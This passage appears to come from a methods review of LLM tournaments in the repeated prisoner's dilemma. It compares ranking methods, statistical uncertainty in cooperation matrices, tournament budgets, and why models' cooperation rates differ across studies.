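The second ranking asks what would happen if users gradually switched to models that earn more. Replicator dynamics starts with equal shares of each model and updates them with this equation:

new share of i = xᵢ × exp(0.1 × fᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ [xⱼ × exp(0.1 × fⱼ)]

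Here xᵢ is model i's current share and fᵢ is its average payoff against the current population. The sum in the denominator makes the shares add up to 1. Payne and Alloui-Cros used a squared score and whole copies for the same purpose, but shares need no rounding.

At the start, A's average payoff is 1.67, so its share is multiplied by exp(0.167) = 1.181. The multipliers for B and C are 1.189 and 1.143. Multiplying each by the starting share of one third gives 0.394 for A and 1.171 for all three together, so A's new share is 0.394 ÷ 1.171 = 33.6%. The second step uses the payoffs against this new population.

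| | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Payoff of A | Payoff of B | Payoff of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.667 | 1.733 | 1.333 |
| After step 1 | 33.6% | 33.9% | 32.5% | 1.661 | 1.718 | 1.323 |
| After step 2 | 33.9% | 34.3% | 31.7% | | | |

B grows fastest at first, but its growth drives out C, the model it exploits. B's share peaks at about 39% after some 20 steps and then falls towards zero. After 1,000 steps, the number used in the study, A has about nine tenths of the population and C has the rest. Tewolde and colleagues rank models by their payoff against this final population. A and C now tie for first place with 2 points, and B is last with about 1.35.

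The third ranking uses deviation ratings, a method from Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*. It treats the choice of model as a game between two users. A coordinator draws a pair of models, i and j, with probability σ(i, j), and tells each user which one to enter. A user who ignores the coordinator and always enters model a gains, on average:

δ(a) = Σ σ(i, j) × [G(a, j) − G(i, j)]

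G(i, j) is what model i earns against model j, and the sum covers every pair. If neither user would gain by ignoring the coordinator, the probabilities form a coarse correlated equilibrium.

There can be many of these equilibria, so the method looks for the one that users would lose most by leaving:

1. Choose the probabilities that make the largest gain as small as possible.
2. Give that gain, as a rating, to the model or models that prevent it from going lower.
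3. Keep those ratings fixed and repeat the process for the remaining models.

Ratings are never above zero, and the best models are closest to it.

In the invented field, no choice of probabilities makes both users lose points by switching to A, so A's rating is 0. The coordinator discourages B and C most by having both users enter A in five draws out of nine and B in the other four. A user who always enters B instead loses 0.8 points in each of the five A draws, and a user who always enters C loses 1 point in each of the four B draws. Both average −0.44 points per draw, so B and C tie for second place.

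The same nine payoffs give three different rankings. Average payoff puts B first, A second and C third. Replicator dynamics puts A and C ahead of B, and deviation rating puts A ahead of B and C.

### Adding copies of a player

Adding a second copy of A to the invented field puts A ahead of B in average payoff, 1.75 to 1.60, much as extra copies put tit-for-tat ahead of always defect in the earlier three-strategy example. Copies can also affect replicator dynamics, because a duplicated model starts with a larger share of the population.

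Adding a copy doesn't change the deviation ratings, because the possible gains stay the same. Switching to the copy gains exactly as much as switching to the original, so the coordinator has no new condition to meet. The coordinator also has no new options, because replacing the copy with the original in any draw leaves all the payoffs unchanged.

Marris and colleagues demonstrate the difference with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players lose points for making the same choice. Ranking by average payoff puts rock first in a balanced field and scissors first when most entrants lean towards paper. Deviation ratings rank all three equally in both fields.

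This protection covers exact copies and exact mixtures of existing players. The two versions of Gemini 3 Flash are similar but not identical, and with only three matches per pairing, even identical models would probably get slightly different payoffs.

A high deviation rating also does not show whether a model is cooperative. If model A does at least as well as model B against every opponent, the method never ranks A below B. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, therefore, no model can rank above one that always defects.

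### How the rankings differ in the data

The next table shows the three measures for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The last column is each model's average rank over the three repetitions, where 1 is best.

| Model | Average payoff | Payoff after replicator dynamics | Rank by deviation rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.815 | 1.932 | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.812 | 1.866 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 1.772 | 1.923 | 4.3 |
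| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 1.771 | 1.974 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1.747 | 1.833 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.701 | 1.799 | 4.7 |

GPT-5.2 leads on two measures and Gemini without reasoning leads on the third. GPT-4o is fifth by both payoffs but second by deviation rating. Many of the gaps between models are small compared with the uncertainty. For example, GPT-5.2 leads Claude by 0.003 points on average payoff, and its standard error is 0.07.

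In a more extreme example, the public goods game with contracts, Claude comes last by average payoff and after replicator dynamics but ties for first by deviation rating. Its average of 0.85 points is below the 1 point each player would earn if all defected, and the standard error is 0.62. Those figures would fit two ordinary repetitions and one in which Claude signed a contract that lost it many points.

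Tewolde and colleagues conclude that the Gemini 3 models perform best overall. Averaged over the four games, a Gemini entrant has the highest payoff under repetition, mediation and contracts, but the two Gemini entrants come last under both versions of reputation. The lead under repetition is narrow, with Gemini without reasoning at 65.0 and Claude at 62.4 on the scale where full cooperation scores 100.

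With contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 113.8 on the same scale, and Claude scored 55.7. Scores can exceed 100 because contracts transfer points between players. Gemini earned more points than it would have under full cooperation, and other players lost points as a result, so its score partly measures its gains from these transfers.

Replicator dynamics also changes the comparison between mechanisms. It lowers the field's average score from 7.2 to 2.1 without a mechanism, as GPT-4o's share shrinks. It raises the score to 99.2 with repetition and to almost exactly 100 with mediation or contracts. (The method can't be applied to reputation, where players have no fixed opponents and so no payoff matrix.)

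This is encouraging, but the 1,000 steps are calculated from a fixed matrix, so no model plays a new match or learns to exploit the others. Selection also favours cooperation only where the rules reward it. In the tournament where matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini took over the population by defecting.

### The same models as defectors and cooperators

Five of the six models look like defectors in the single-round games alone. With contracts or repetition, the six as a group cooperated in most rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3 Flash was also the most cooperative of the 16 models in Affonso's round-robin, which used ten-round matches. A cooperation rate therefore describes a model's behavior under particular rules, and a cooperation matrix is hard to interpret without knowing those rules.

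A single sentence added to the prompt can have a similar effect. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, most of them newer, in the single-round prisoner's dilemma. Without the added sentence, all except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The researchers then told each model how similar it was to its opponent, on a scale from 0 to 100%.

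Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in seven of ten answers, and not at all at 100%. When models cooperated, they often reasoned that a similar opponent would probably make the same choice, so cooperating would lead to mutual cooperation.

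Kundu and colleagues also had five of the models play each other with similarity scores based on their answers to real tests. The models cooperated about 2% of the time when the score came from a difficult exam, on which their answers differed widely, and about 73% of the time when it came from a set of moral questions.

They conclude that the better versions of this method rank second among the mechanisms, just above mediation. But they compare their prisoner's dilemma results with averages over all four games in the earlier study. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, mediation reached 83% and repetition 77%, so 73% would come fourth. The two studies also used different models.

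Where the score came from had little effect on how the models played. In one test, Kundu and colleagues told them it was based on random coin tosses or die rolls, which have no bearing on how an opponent will play. Of the five models tested, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B generally treated such scores as noise. Even those two cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the random score was 100%.

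## How much uncertainty a cooperation matrix carries

A complete prisoner's dilemma matrix for Affonso's 16 models is less precise than one might expect from his dataset of 826,990 choices. The matrix needs only 13,600 of those choices, and many of them are easy to predict from earlier ones.

A model's average over the whole field can describe how it played against those opponents to within a few points, but it is a much less accurate guide to how the model would play against others. A single cell, based on three or five matches, is even less accurate.

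### Why a round is not an independent observation

The more a player responds to its opponent, the more its rounds depend on one another. For example, if two grim triggers play ten rounds and one defects by accident in round two, both defect from round four at the latest, so the last seven rounds provide no new information.

Affonso reports how much each model's cooperation rate varied from match to match. If rounds were independent, a model that cooperates at rate p would have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/10) across ten-round matches. The design effect is the square of the ratio of the observed standard deviation to this one. Ten divided by the design effect is the number of independent rounds that would estimate p as precisely as one match does.

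| Model | Reciprocation minus forgiveness | Actual standard deviation | If rounds were independent | Independent rounds per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63 points | 39.0 | 15.5 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 49 points | 34.0 | 15.8 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28 points | 27.1 | 15.2 | 3.2 |
| Ministral 14B | 24 points | 18.6 | 15.3 | 6.8 |

These standard deviations cover ten games and all opponents, so part of the extra variation comes from differences between games and opponents. Whatever the cause, treating rounds as independent would make the averages look too precise. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it would give a 95% interval of ±1.3 points. Affonso's table gives ±3.3 because its sample size is the number of matches, not rounds.

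The same mistake occurs in ordinary tests of language models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. The standard error was about three times as large when he accounted for this grouping as when he treated every question as independent.

The two cells that a match fills are also not independent measurements, because the players respond to each other. If one plays tit-for-tat, for example, the two players' counts of cooperative moves differ by at most one, so either cell almost determines the other.

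Every model appears in many cells, so in a tournament of 16 models, each of the 120 pairs shares a player with 28 others. A model that always defects lowers one cell in every other model's row.

Political scientists have the same problem with data on pairs of countries. *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations* (Carlson, Incerti and Aronow, 2021) gives the example of United States trade with Britain and with France. A change in the American economy affects both figures, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

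### Splitting a cell into its parts

Psychologists developed a model for this kind of data in the late 1970s. David Kenny and Larry La Voie called it the social relations model, after a former department at Harvard, Kenny writes. It was designed for studies in which every member of a group rates or interacts with every other member. For a cooperation matrix, it takes this form:

cooperation of i with j in one match = mean + actor effect of i + partner effect of j + relationship effect of i with j + error

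The actor effect is how much more a model cooperates than the average model. The partner effect is how much more cooperation a model receives than average. The relationship effect is what remains of a particular pairing's cooperation after subtracting the overall average and both of these effects. The error is the variation between matches of the same pairing.

Suppose the mean cooperation rate is 50%, model A's actor effect is +10 points and model B's partner effect is −15. A should then cooperate with B 45% of the time. If A's true long-run rate with B is 50%, the relationship effect is +5 points. If A cooperates 58% of the time in five matches with B, the average error is +8 points. With only one match per pair, we could not separate the relationship effect from the error.

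The model also includes two correlations, generalised reciprocity and dyadic reciprocity. Generalised reciprocity means that players who cooperate a lot also receive a lot of cooperation. Dyadic reciprocity means that if A is unusually cooperative with B, then B is unusually cooperative with A. Both are likely to be high in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because players respond to each other's moves.

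The small matrix by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos shows how the actor-partner model works and where it fails. Three of their four language models always cooperated with each other, and cooperation in any pairing with Llama-3-8B was about 5%, so the mean of the 12 cross-play cells is 52.5%. In the fit to these cells, each language model's actor and partner effects are equal, at −71.25 points for Llama-3-8B and +23.75 for each of the others. For Llama-3-70B against Llama-3-8B, the predicted rate is 52.5 + 23.75 − 71.25 = 5%, which matches the observed rate.

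For Llama-3-8B against its own copy, however, the same effects predict a cooperation rate of −90%, while the actual rate was 2%. Adding effects can give impossible results when rates are close to 0 or 100%. Kenny (1998), in *Social Relations Modeling Information*, says that the social relations model is meant for measurements on a scale, not yes-or-no data. *Dyadic Reciprocity as a Function of Covariates* (2020) presents a version for proportions, which suits cooperation rates better.

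Llama-3-8B has a low partner effect, meaning that the other models cooperate less with it, because it defects on them. When players respond to each other, actor and partner effects describe the results of the game but need not be separate traits.

### Three standard errors for the same average

A hypothetical tournament shows how much the choice of method matters. Each of 16 models plays five ten-round matches against every other model. The standard deviation is 15 percentage points for partner effects, 10 for relationship effects and 20 for matches within a pairing. One model cooperates in 50% of its 750 rounds, which are spread over 75 matches against 15 opponents.

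| What the researcher counts | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds, as if independent | 50 ÷ √750 | 1.8 points |
| Matches, with the field held fixed | 20 ÷ √75 | 2.3 points |
| Opponents, as a sample of possible opponents | √((15² + 10²) ÷ 15 + 20² ÷ 75) | 5.2 points |

The 2.3 figure measures how much the average would vary if the same 16 models replayed the tournament, and the 5.2 figure measures how much it would vary if the model met 15 different opponents of the same general kind. With only 15 opponents, the 5.2 figure gives a 95% interval of about ±11 points. The 1.8 figure measures neither kind of variation, because it relies on a false assumption about rounds.

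A researcher can calculate the larger standard error without knowing its components, by dividing the standard deviation of the 15 cells in the model's row by √15. That standard deviation already includes differences between opponents and noise from the matches. Here it would be about 20 points, which again gives a standard error of 5.2 points.

The appropriate standard error depends on the claim. "GPT-4o Mini cooperated more than DeepSeek V3 in this tournament" is about a fixed set of opponents, whereas "GPT-4o Mini is more cooperative than DeepSeek V3" implies that the result would hold against other opponents too.

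Even a standard error of 5.2 may be too small, since the social relations model assumes that the players are a random sample from a larger population, as Kenny explains in *Mathematics of the SRM*. Researchers instead choose entrants because they are available, cheap or popular, and many are versions of one another. If the 15 opponents were five families of three identical models, the standard error would rise to 8.4.

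### What more matches can buy

Repeating matches reduces only the last part of the calculation. The next table continues the invented example.

| Matches per pair | Standard error, fixed field | Standard error, opponents as a sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| 50 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.7 |

Going from five to 50 matches costs ten times as much and lowers the last figure from 5.2 to 4.7.

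Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this limit for a coding test. They had 16 models attempt each of 99 programming problems five times. For a typical model, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval by only 14% compared with a single run, because most of the uncertainty came from which problems were in the test. In the invented tournament, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 33%, and five matches would narrow it by 25%.

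Zhou and colleagues treated all runs as independent, which gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems but about twice as wide as it should be for the same 99 problems. In the invented tournament, counting each round as an independent observation gives an interval that is too narrow for both purposes, because rounds of a match affect each other, unlike runs of a coding problem.

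A single cell benefits much more from extra matches. With five matches, its standard error is 20 ÷ √5 = 8.9 points. The researcher also has to estimate the standard deviation from those five matches, so the 95% interval is about ±25 points. If a cell shows 50%, the true rate could be anywhere from 25 to 75%.

The usual formula fails when all five matches are unbroken cooperation, because the standard deviation is then zero and the interval shrinks to exactly 100%. But five such matches are consistent with a pairing that cooperates fully in only 48% of its matches. If the pairing defects throughout the other 52%, its true cooperation rate is 48%. With three matches per pair, as in the tournaments by Tewolde and colleagues, the figure is 29%.

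Setting the temperature to 0 makes repeated matches more alike, but Miller advises against lowering it to gain precision, because doing so changes the behaviour being measured. In one of his examples, the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0, each probability becomes either 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions, and repetition cannot reduce that variance. Similarly, a model that cooperates in 55% of its opening moves in a tournament could always open with cooperation at temperature 0.

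### Comparing two models

Two models that met the same opponents can be compared more precisely than their separate confidence intervals suggest. An opponent that provokes defection from everyone lowers both models' average cooperation rates but has little effect on the difference between them. Miller recommends taking the difference between two models on each question, then averaging those differences. In a tournament, the difference is taken for each shared opponent instead.

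In the invented field, two models share 14 opponents. The standard error of the difference between them is √(2 × (10² ÷ 14 + 20² ÷ 70)) = 5.1 points. Combining their separate standard errors would give 7.3 points, because that calculation doesn't account for the shared opponents.

Overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are tied. *TraceDance* (2026) compares nine models on 107 benchmarks for AI agents. The 95% interval was 28.7 to 38.2% for the top model, Claude Opus 4.8, and 24.8 to 34.0% for the second, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Yet Claude came first in 99.9% of resamples, and the interval for the difference was 1.7 to 6.6 points.

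In the same analysis, the second to fifth models were statistically tied, as were the sixth to ninth. In Zhou and colleagues' coding test, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking were also too close to separate.

### Many cells and many comparisons

Comparing every pair of averages among sixteen models takes 120 tests. If all the models were equally cooperative, about six differences would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level.

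The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. In the invented field, a difference between two models must then reach about 18 points to count as significant, compared with 10 for a single planned comparison. A less strict method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. The researcher sorts the 120 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × its position ÷ 120. That result and all those before it count as findings.

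The problem is worse for single cells. If all 240 cross-play cells had a true cooperation rate of 50%, five matches per pair would still produce a highest cell of about 75% and a lowest of about 25%. Chance alone would account for the 50-point gap between them in the heat map.

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) studies ways to predict when AI agents will fail and includes a grid of 240 results. The method did worse than guessing in 91 of them, but only 21 had a 95% interval entirely below the level of guessing. The study relies on patterns across many cells and treats individual cells as weak evidence.

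Affonso reports effect sizes and intervals for a few kinds of comparison, such as trends within a company, instead of testing every possible pair. This keeps the number of tests small, and he describes the comparisons as chosen in advance. But researchers still need to correct for multiple comparisons when they test a pattern they noticed only after looking at the results.

Llama 3.3 70B was the only one of 25 models to cooperate more after defection, so this result might be due to chance. If rounds are independent, the difference is 5.7 standard errors, well above the threshold of about 3.1 after correcting for 25 models. That makes chance an unlikely explanation, but pooling different rounds and opponents could still account for the difference.

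### Resampling whole matches

Bootstrapping, which resamples whole matches, can test a model's strategy type and also give intervals for the entries in a cooperation matrix. When the set of models is fixed, the researcher resamples each pair's matches several thousand times and recalculates the matrix each time. Both players' moves in a match are kept together because they depend on each other. An entry's 95% interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of its recalculated values. The same method gives an interval for each model's rank, and this interval is often more informative than the rank itself.

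With few matches per pair, the bootstrap underestimates the noise. Its variance is (m − 1)/m times what it should be, where m is the number of matches per pair. The standard error is about 11% too small with five matches and 29% too small with two. With one match, every resample is identical, so the uncertainty appears to be zero. Multiplying the variance by m/(m − 1) corrects the bias, but this requires at least two matches, so it can't be done for tournaments that ran only once.

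To generalise beyond the models in the tournament, a researcher has to resample opponents too. A researcher comparing models should use the same opponents for all of them in each draw. Zhou and colleagues did the equivalent with coding problems.

Resampling cannot make up for too few repeats. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave agents the same task ten times and found that they took between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions on average. In a bootstrap analysis, ranking models by a single run gave the wrong order 29.3% of the time.

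### Standard errors for pairs

Researchers often want to know whether a feature of a pair, such as both models coming from the same company, affects cooperation. They can test this with regression, but the usual standard errors treat each pair as independent evidence.

*Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (Aronow, Samii and Assenova, 2013) derives a standard error that allows for a relationship between any two pairs that share a member. The method compares the regression's errors for all such pairs. For example, if the regression overestimates cooperation in one of GPT-5 Nano's pairings, it may also overestimate it in the others, and the standard error increases to reflect this.

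A reanalysis of a well-known study of military conflict used 39,988 observations of 146 countries. The standard error for the effect of alliances was 0.069 when all observations were treated as independent, 0.175 after grouping repeated observations of the same pair, and 0.265 after also allowing for shared countries. One of the study's original findings, about membership of international organisations, was no longer significant.

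Carlson and colleagues then reanalysed articles that a leading journal had published over six years. Because the original analyses ignored dependence between pairs, their standard errors were about half as large as they should have been. After correction, 67% of the significant findings remained significant.

This method is of limited use for current tournaments. In simulations by Aronow and colleagues, it was reliable with about 50 to 100 units, far more than the six or 16 models in most matrices. Repeated observations don't solve this, because reliability depends on the number of units, whether countries or models.

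### Multilevel models

A multilevel model estimates the actor, partner and relationship effects and how much each varies. *Methods and Software for the Multilevel Social Relations Model* (2019), a tutorial, uses one to analyse who asks whom for advice in an organisation. There, 23% of the unexplained variance came from the person asking, 43% from the person asked and 34% from the particular pair. The same analysis of a cooperation matrix would show how much of the variation comes from the language models themselves and how much from their opponents.

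The model would also improve the estimates for single cells. Suppose that the actor and partner effects predict a rate of 50% for a cell, but five matches average 80%. In the invented tournament, the relationship effects have a variance of 10² = 100, and the average of five matches has an error variance of 20² ÷ 5 = 80. The cell's own data therefore get a weight of 100 ÷ 180 = 56%, and the estimated rate is 67%. If the 80% came from only two matches, the weight would fall to one third and the estimate to 60%. This adjustment reduces the number of cells that look extreme by chance.

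Language models also come in families, and a multilevel model can include family effects. *Multilevel modelling of double-sampled clustered social networks with individual-level data* (2026) gives actor and partner effects to households as well as to the people in them. Companies could replace households, with language models replacing people. A version for cooperation counts would also need a term for each match, because otherwise it would treat the rounds as independent.

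The main limit is again the number of models. Even if every cell were known exactly, an observed partner spread of 15 points across 16 models would be consistent with a true spread of 11 to 23 points. With six models, the range would be 9 to 37. The larger standard error of 5.2 depends on this spread, so it is uncertain too.

### A tournament with more than 100 models

The forum post *LLMs play prisoner’s Dilemma* describes a round-robin of more than 100 models with about 10,000 repeated games. One hundred models form 4,950 pairs, so each pair met about twice and each model played about 200 games.

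If the spreads were the same as in the invented tournament and opponents were treated as a sample, the average of a model that met 99 opponents twice each would have a standard error of 2.3 points. Dividing the same 10,000 games among 16 models would allow 83 games per pair, but each model would meet only 15 opponents, and the standard error would be 4.7 points, about twice as large.

However, each cell then contains almost no information. With two games per cell, the interval is about ±28 points even if the researcher already knows how much results vary from game to game. The number of possible comparisons between models also rises to 4,950, and about 250 of them would look significant by chance if all the models were equal.

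The post's main claim is that larger models defect less than smaller ones in the same series. The strength of the evidence for this depends much more on the number of series than on the number of games. If size made no difference, the larger model would defect less in about half of all series. Six out of six series would then fit the claim by chance once in 64 times, however many games each model had played. This calculation assumes that the series are independent, but series from the same company are not fully independent.

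Other tournaments only partly support the claim. In Affonso's round-robin, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini cooperated more than their smaller Nano counterparts, and Affonso suggests that cooperation rises with size within a generation. But Claude Opus was 1.4 points more cooperative than Sonnet in version 4.5 and 0.6 points more in version 4.6, and both gaps are much smaller than their margins of error.

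The small matrix by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos fits the claim for the two Llama models, but those models' self-play results reversed when the options had neutral names. The two Qwen sizes in that matrix cooperated at nearly the same rates, so they show no effect of size.

A larger model may also differ from a smaller one in other ways. Tewolde and colleagues cite recent work in which models with stronger reasoning cooperated less. If newer and larger models also reason better, comparisons across releases could show the opposite of the trend within a series. The claim about size is plausible for some series, including OpenAI's small models, but not as a general rule.

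The post also singles out GLM-4.5, which reached the top 15 while cooperating often. This may well be a real result, since 200 games are enough to measure one model's win rate to within about 7 points. But among more than 100 models, a few are likely to be exceptions to almost any pattern.

### Dividing a budget

A round-robin with n models, m matches per pair and R rounds per match requires this many model calls:

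calls = n × (n − 1) × m × R

Adding self-play changes n − 1 to n + 1. With opponents treated as a sample, the standard error of a model's average is:

√((partner variance + relationship variance + match variance ÷ m) ÷ (n − 1))

For a fixed number of calls, a tournament with four times as many matches per pair can include only about half as many models. The standard error is smallest when m, the number of matches per pair, is roughly the match variance divided by the sum of the partner and relationship variances. In the invented tournament, this is 400 ÷ 325, or about 1.2 matches per pair.

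Zhou and colleagues derive a similar rule for coding tests, in which repetition becomes worthwhile when adding new problems takes a lot of resources. Adding a model to a round-robin also takes a lot of resources, because the new model has to play all the others.

The next table compares ways of using about twice as many calls as the original design. For the 20-round design, it assumes that the extra rounds are as strongly related as the first ten.

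| Models | Matches per pair | Rounds | Calls | Average, fixed field | Average, opponents as a sample | Single cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 10 | 12,000 | 2.3 | 5.2 | 8.9 |
| 16 | 10 | 10 | 24,000 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| 16 | 5 | 20 | 24,000 | 1.9 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 22 | 5 | 10 | 23,100 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| 35 | 2 | 10 | 23,800 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 14.1 |
| 49 | 1 | 10 | 23,520 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 20.0 |

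The last three columns are standard errors in percentage points. Lengthening matches reduces these errors less than adding matches does, and it also changes the game, because match length affects whether cooperation is advantageous.

For general claims about how cooperative models are, the design with 35 models and two matches per pair is the best of these. It is as precise as the design with 49 models, and the second match lets researchers separate relationship effects from noise. If only 16 models are of interest, the money is better spent on more matches per pair.

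Questions about particular pairings need a separate allotment of matches. Measuring one cell to within 10 points takes about 16 matches, or 320 calls. Measuring all 120 pairs that precisely would take 38,400 calls, so it makes sense to choose a few important pairings in advance and play those more often.

The rule also holds only if each new model adds a different kind of opponent. Adding 19 versions of models already in the tournament would take as many calls as adding 19 new models, but would reduce the uncertainty much less.

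## Where the tournaments agree, where they disagree, and why

Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round it played against other models in one study and in 19.9% of its rounds in another. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large, and several other models have smaller gaps between studies.

Across tournament designs, recent models almost always defect in a single round, most keep cooperating in a longer match once both players are doing so, and Gemini models quickly stop cooperating with a defector. But a model's cooperation rate depends heavily on the prompt, and adding one sentence can make a mostly cooperative model always defect. There is also little evidence that cooperation in a tournament predicts how a model will negotiate.

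### The designs side by side

The table covers the main tournaments in which models chose their own moves. It lists payoffs in the order temptation, reward, punishment, sucker's payoff. A dash marks a setting that the comparisons below do not use.

| | Akata and colleagues | Payne and Alloui-Cros | Affonso | Pal and colleagues, direct matches | Tewolde and colleagues, repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
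| Models | 5 | 5, two or three at a time | 25 | 5 | 6 |
| Opponents | Each other and copies | Mostly fixed strategies | 16 models: each other, copies and fixed strategies; 9 larger models: fixed strategies only | Each other and copies | Each other and copies |
| Payoffs | 10, 8, 5, 0 | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 5, 3, 1, 0 in the standard game | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Ending | 10 rounds, announced | Stopping probability of 10, 25 or 75%, announced | 10 rounds, announced | "10 rounds" or "at least 10 rounds" | 80% chance of another round, announced |
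| Stated goal | – | – | None | Reward is total points | Maximise own points |
| Labels | J and F | C and D | One of six letter pairs | L and R | A0 and A1 |
| Temperature | 0 | – | 1 | 0, except GPT-5 | Models state percentages |
| Matches per pair | 1 | 1 per phase | 5, or 1 for the larger models | 1 per prompt | 3 |

The newest models in these tournaments, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, came out before mid-2026. Newer versions have since replaced them, so none of these results describe the current generation.

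### Findings that hold across designs

When the game lasts only one round, recent models nearly always defect. Pal and colleagues, Tewolde and colleagues, and Kundu and colleagues all found this in separate experiments. Llama 3.3 70B is one exception. GPT-4o is a partial exception, since it cooperated about half the time in one of these experiments and never in another.

Models also cooperate more with opponents who cooperate. When de Melo and colleagues tested Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, the three cooperated in 74.4% of rounds with generous opponents and 33.4% with extortionate ones. The gap was larger for newer models. In Affonso's data, 24 of 25 models cooperated more often after cooperation than after defection.

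Gemini models were fairly consistently unforgiving across studies. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated after at most 15% of defections in the tournaments with changing populations and 11% in Affonso's, and the Gemini 3 models forgave even less. When Pal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for its strategy, it never cooperated right after being exploited, but it cooperated after 42% of mutual defections.

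Gemini also responds to how long a match will last. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped cooperating when the stopping probability was 75%. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened with cooperation in 49 of 50 answers when the probability was 1%, but in fewer than half when it was 50%. Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro always defected in an announced last round, but Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in the announced last round of all its direct matches, so last-round defection may be specific to newer versions.

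Claude models usually open with cooperation, and several keep cooperating in the last round. Affonso found this for three of the four large Claude models, and Claude Sonnet 4 did the same in its direct matches. In the experiment by de Melo and colleagues, Claude 3.5 was the most cooperative of the three older models in the last round.

The studies disagree about how forgiving Claude is. Claude Sonnet 4's stated strategy, Forgiver, would cooperate in every other round against an opponent that always defects, a forgiveness rate of about 50%. The large Claude models in Affonso's study had rates of 4 to 9%. These models were newer and saw the whole match instead of one earlier round, and either difference could have affected the rates.

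### Why Llama's results conflict

Differences between Llama's opponents can't explain the conflict, because Llama responded differently to the same move. In the direct matches, it always cooperated with opponents who had just cooperated, but in Affonso's study it did so only 14.3% of the time.

The pooling of ten games in Affonso's average doesn't explain the conflict either. Llama's cooperation rate varied so little between matches that at most five of the 346 could have been fully cooperative. If Llama had played the prisoner's dilemma as it did in Pal and colleagues' study, many more matches should have been fully cooperative, since its opponents included tit-for-tat and always cooperate.

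Both studies also used the standard payoffs and announced a ten-round match, and neither told the model to maximise its points. They used different temperatures, but that is unlikely to explain the disagreement. At temperature 0, Llama gave its more probable answer, which was to cooperate, so at temperature 1 the same prompt would still produce cooperation at least half the time.

Affonso's option labels are another possible cause. In a supplementary note, he writes that cooperation might be option J in one round and option F in the next. His methods section mentions only a shuffled order, with one pair of letters for the whole match. If the letters did change meaning between rounds and the history kept the old letters, "you chose J" could mean cooperation in one line and defection in the next. A model would have to work out from the points what had happened.

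That would make the history hard to read, but it would not produce Llama's result by itself. A model that chose letters without understanding them would cooperate about half the time, while Llama cooperated about a fifth of the time. GPT-4o Mini, an older and fairly weak model, cooperated after 67% of its opponents' cooperative moves and only 18% of their defections, so it could evidently tell the two apart most of the time. Affonso has released his code and match records, so other researchers can check what happened to the labels.

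The remaining difference is whether the models could write before they chose. Pal and colleagues required a single letter with no explanation, while Affonso let the models explain their choices. Llama may cooperate by default but reason its way to the textbook answer when it can write first. Its explanations used "optimal" slightly more often than "cooperate", whereas Claude Opus 4.6 used "cooperate" about seven times as often as "optimal". This evidence is only suggestive, and a direct test would give Llama the same prompt with and without the chance to explain its choice.

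There are also reasons to doubt that Llama understood the game in the study where it cooperated. It cooperated in all 50 single-round games. Pal and colleagues also tried payoffs under which mutual defection earned each player 10 points, the same as mutual cooperation. Defecting then always earned a player 10 points more than cooperating, so cooperation could only transfer points to the opponent. Llama still opened with cooperation 50 times out of 50, and it cooperated after being exploited 47 times out of 50, up from 17 when mutual defection earned 9 points.

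Like Llama, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o opened with cooperation every time under those payoffs, while Gemini did so 14 times and GPT-5 eight times. The result may reflect generosity, but a failure to take in the payoffs seems at least as likely.

Comprehension questions can help separate the two. *Nicer Than Humans* quizzed models on the rules and the record of earlier rounds. Most tournaments report no such check, which makes an odd result like Llama's much harder to interpret.

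### GPT-5 and its smaller versions

GPT-5 cooperated with every opponent in the direct matches until an announced last round. In Affonso's study, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano cooperated 6.3% and 1.5% of the time. Different opponents are not the main reason for this gap, because the two small models rarely cooperated even after their opponents did.

The results come from different models, so they don't contradict each other. No study has tested all three models under the same conditions, and Pal and colleagues ran GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting.

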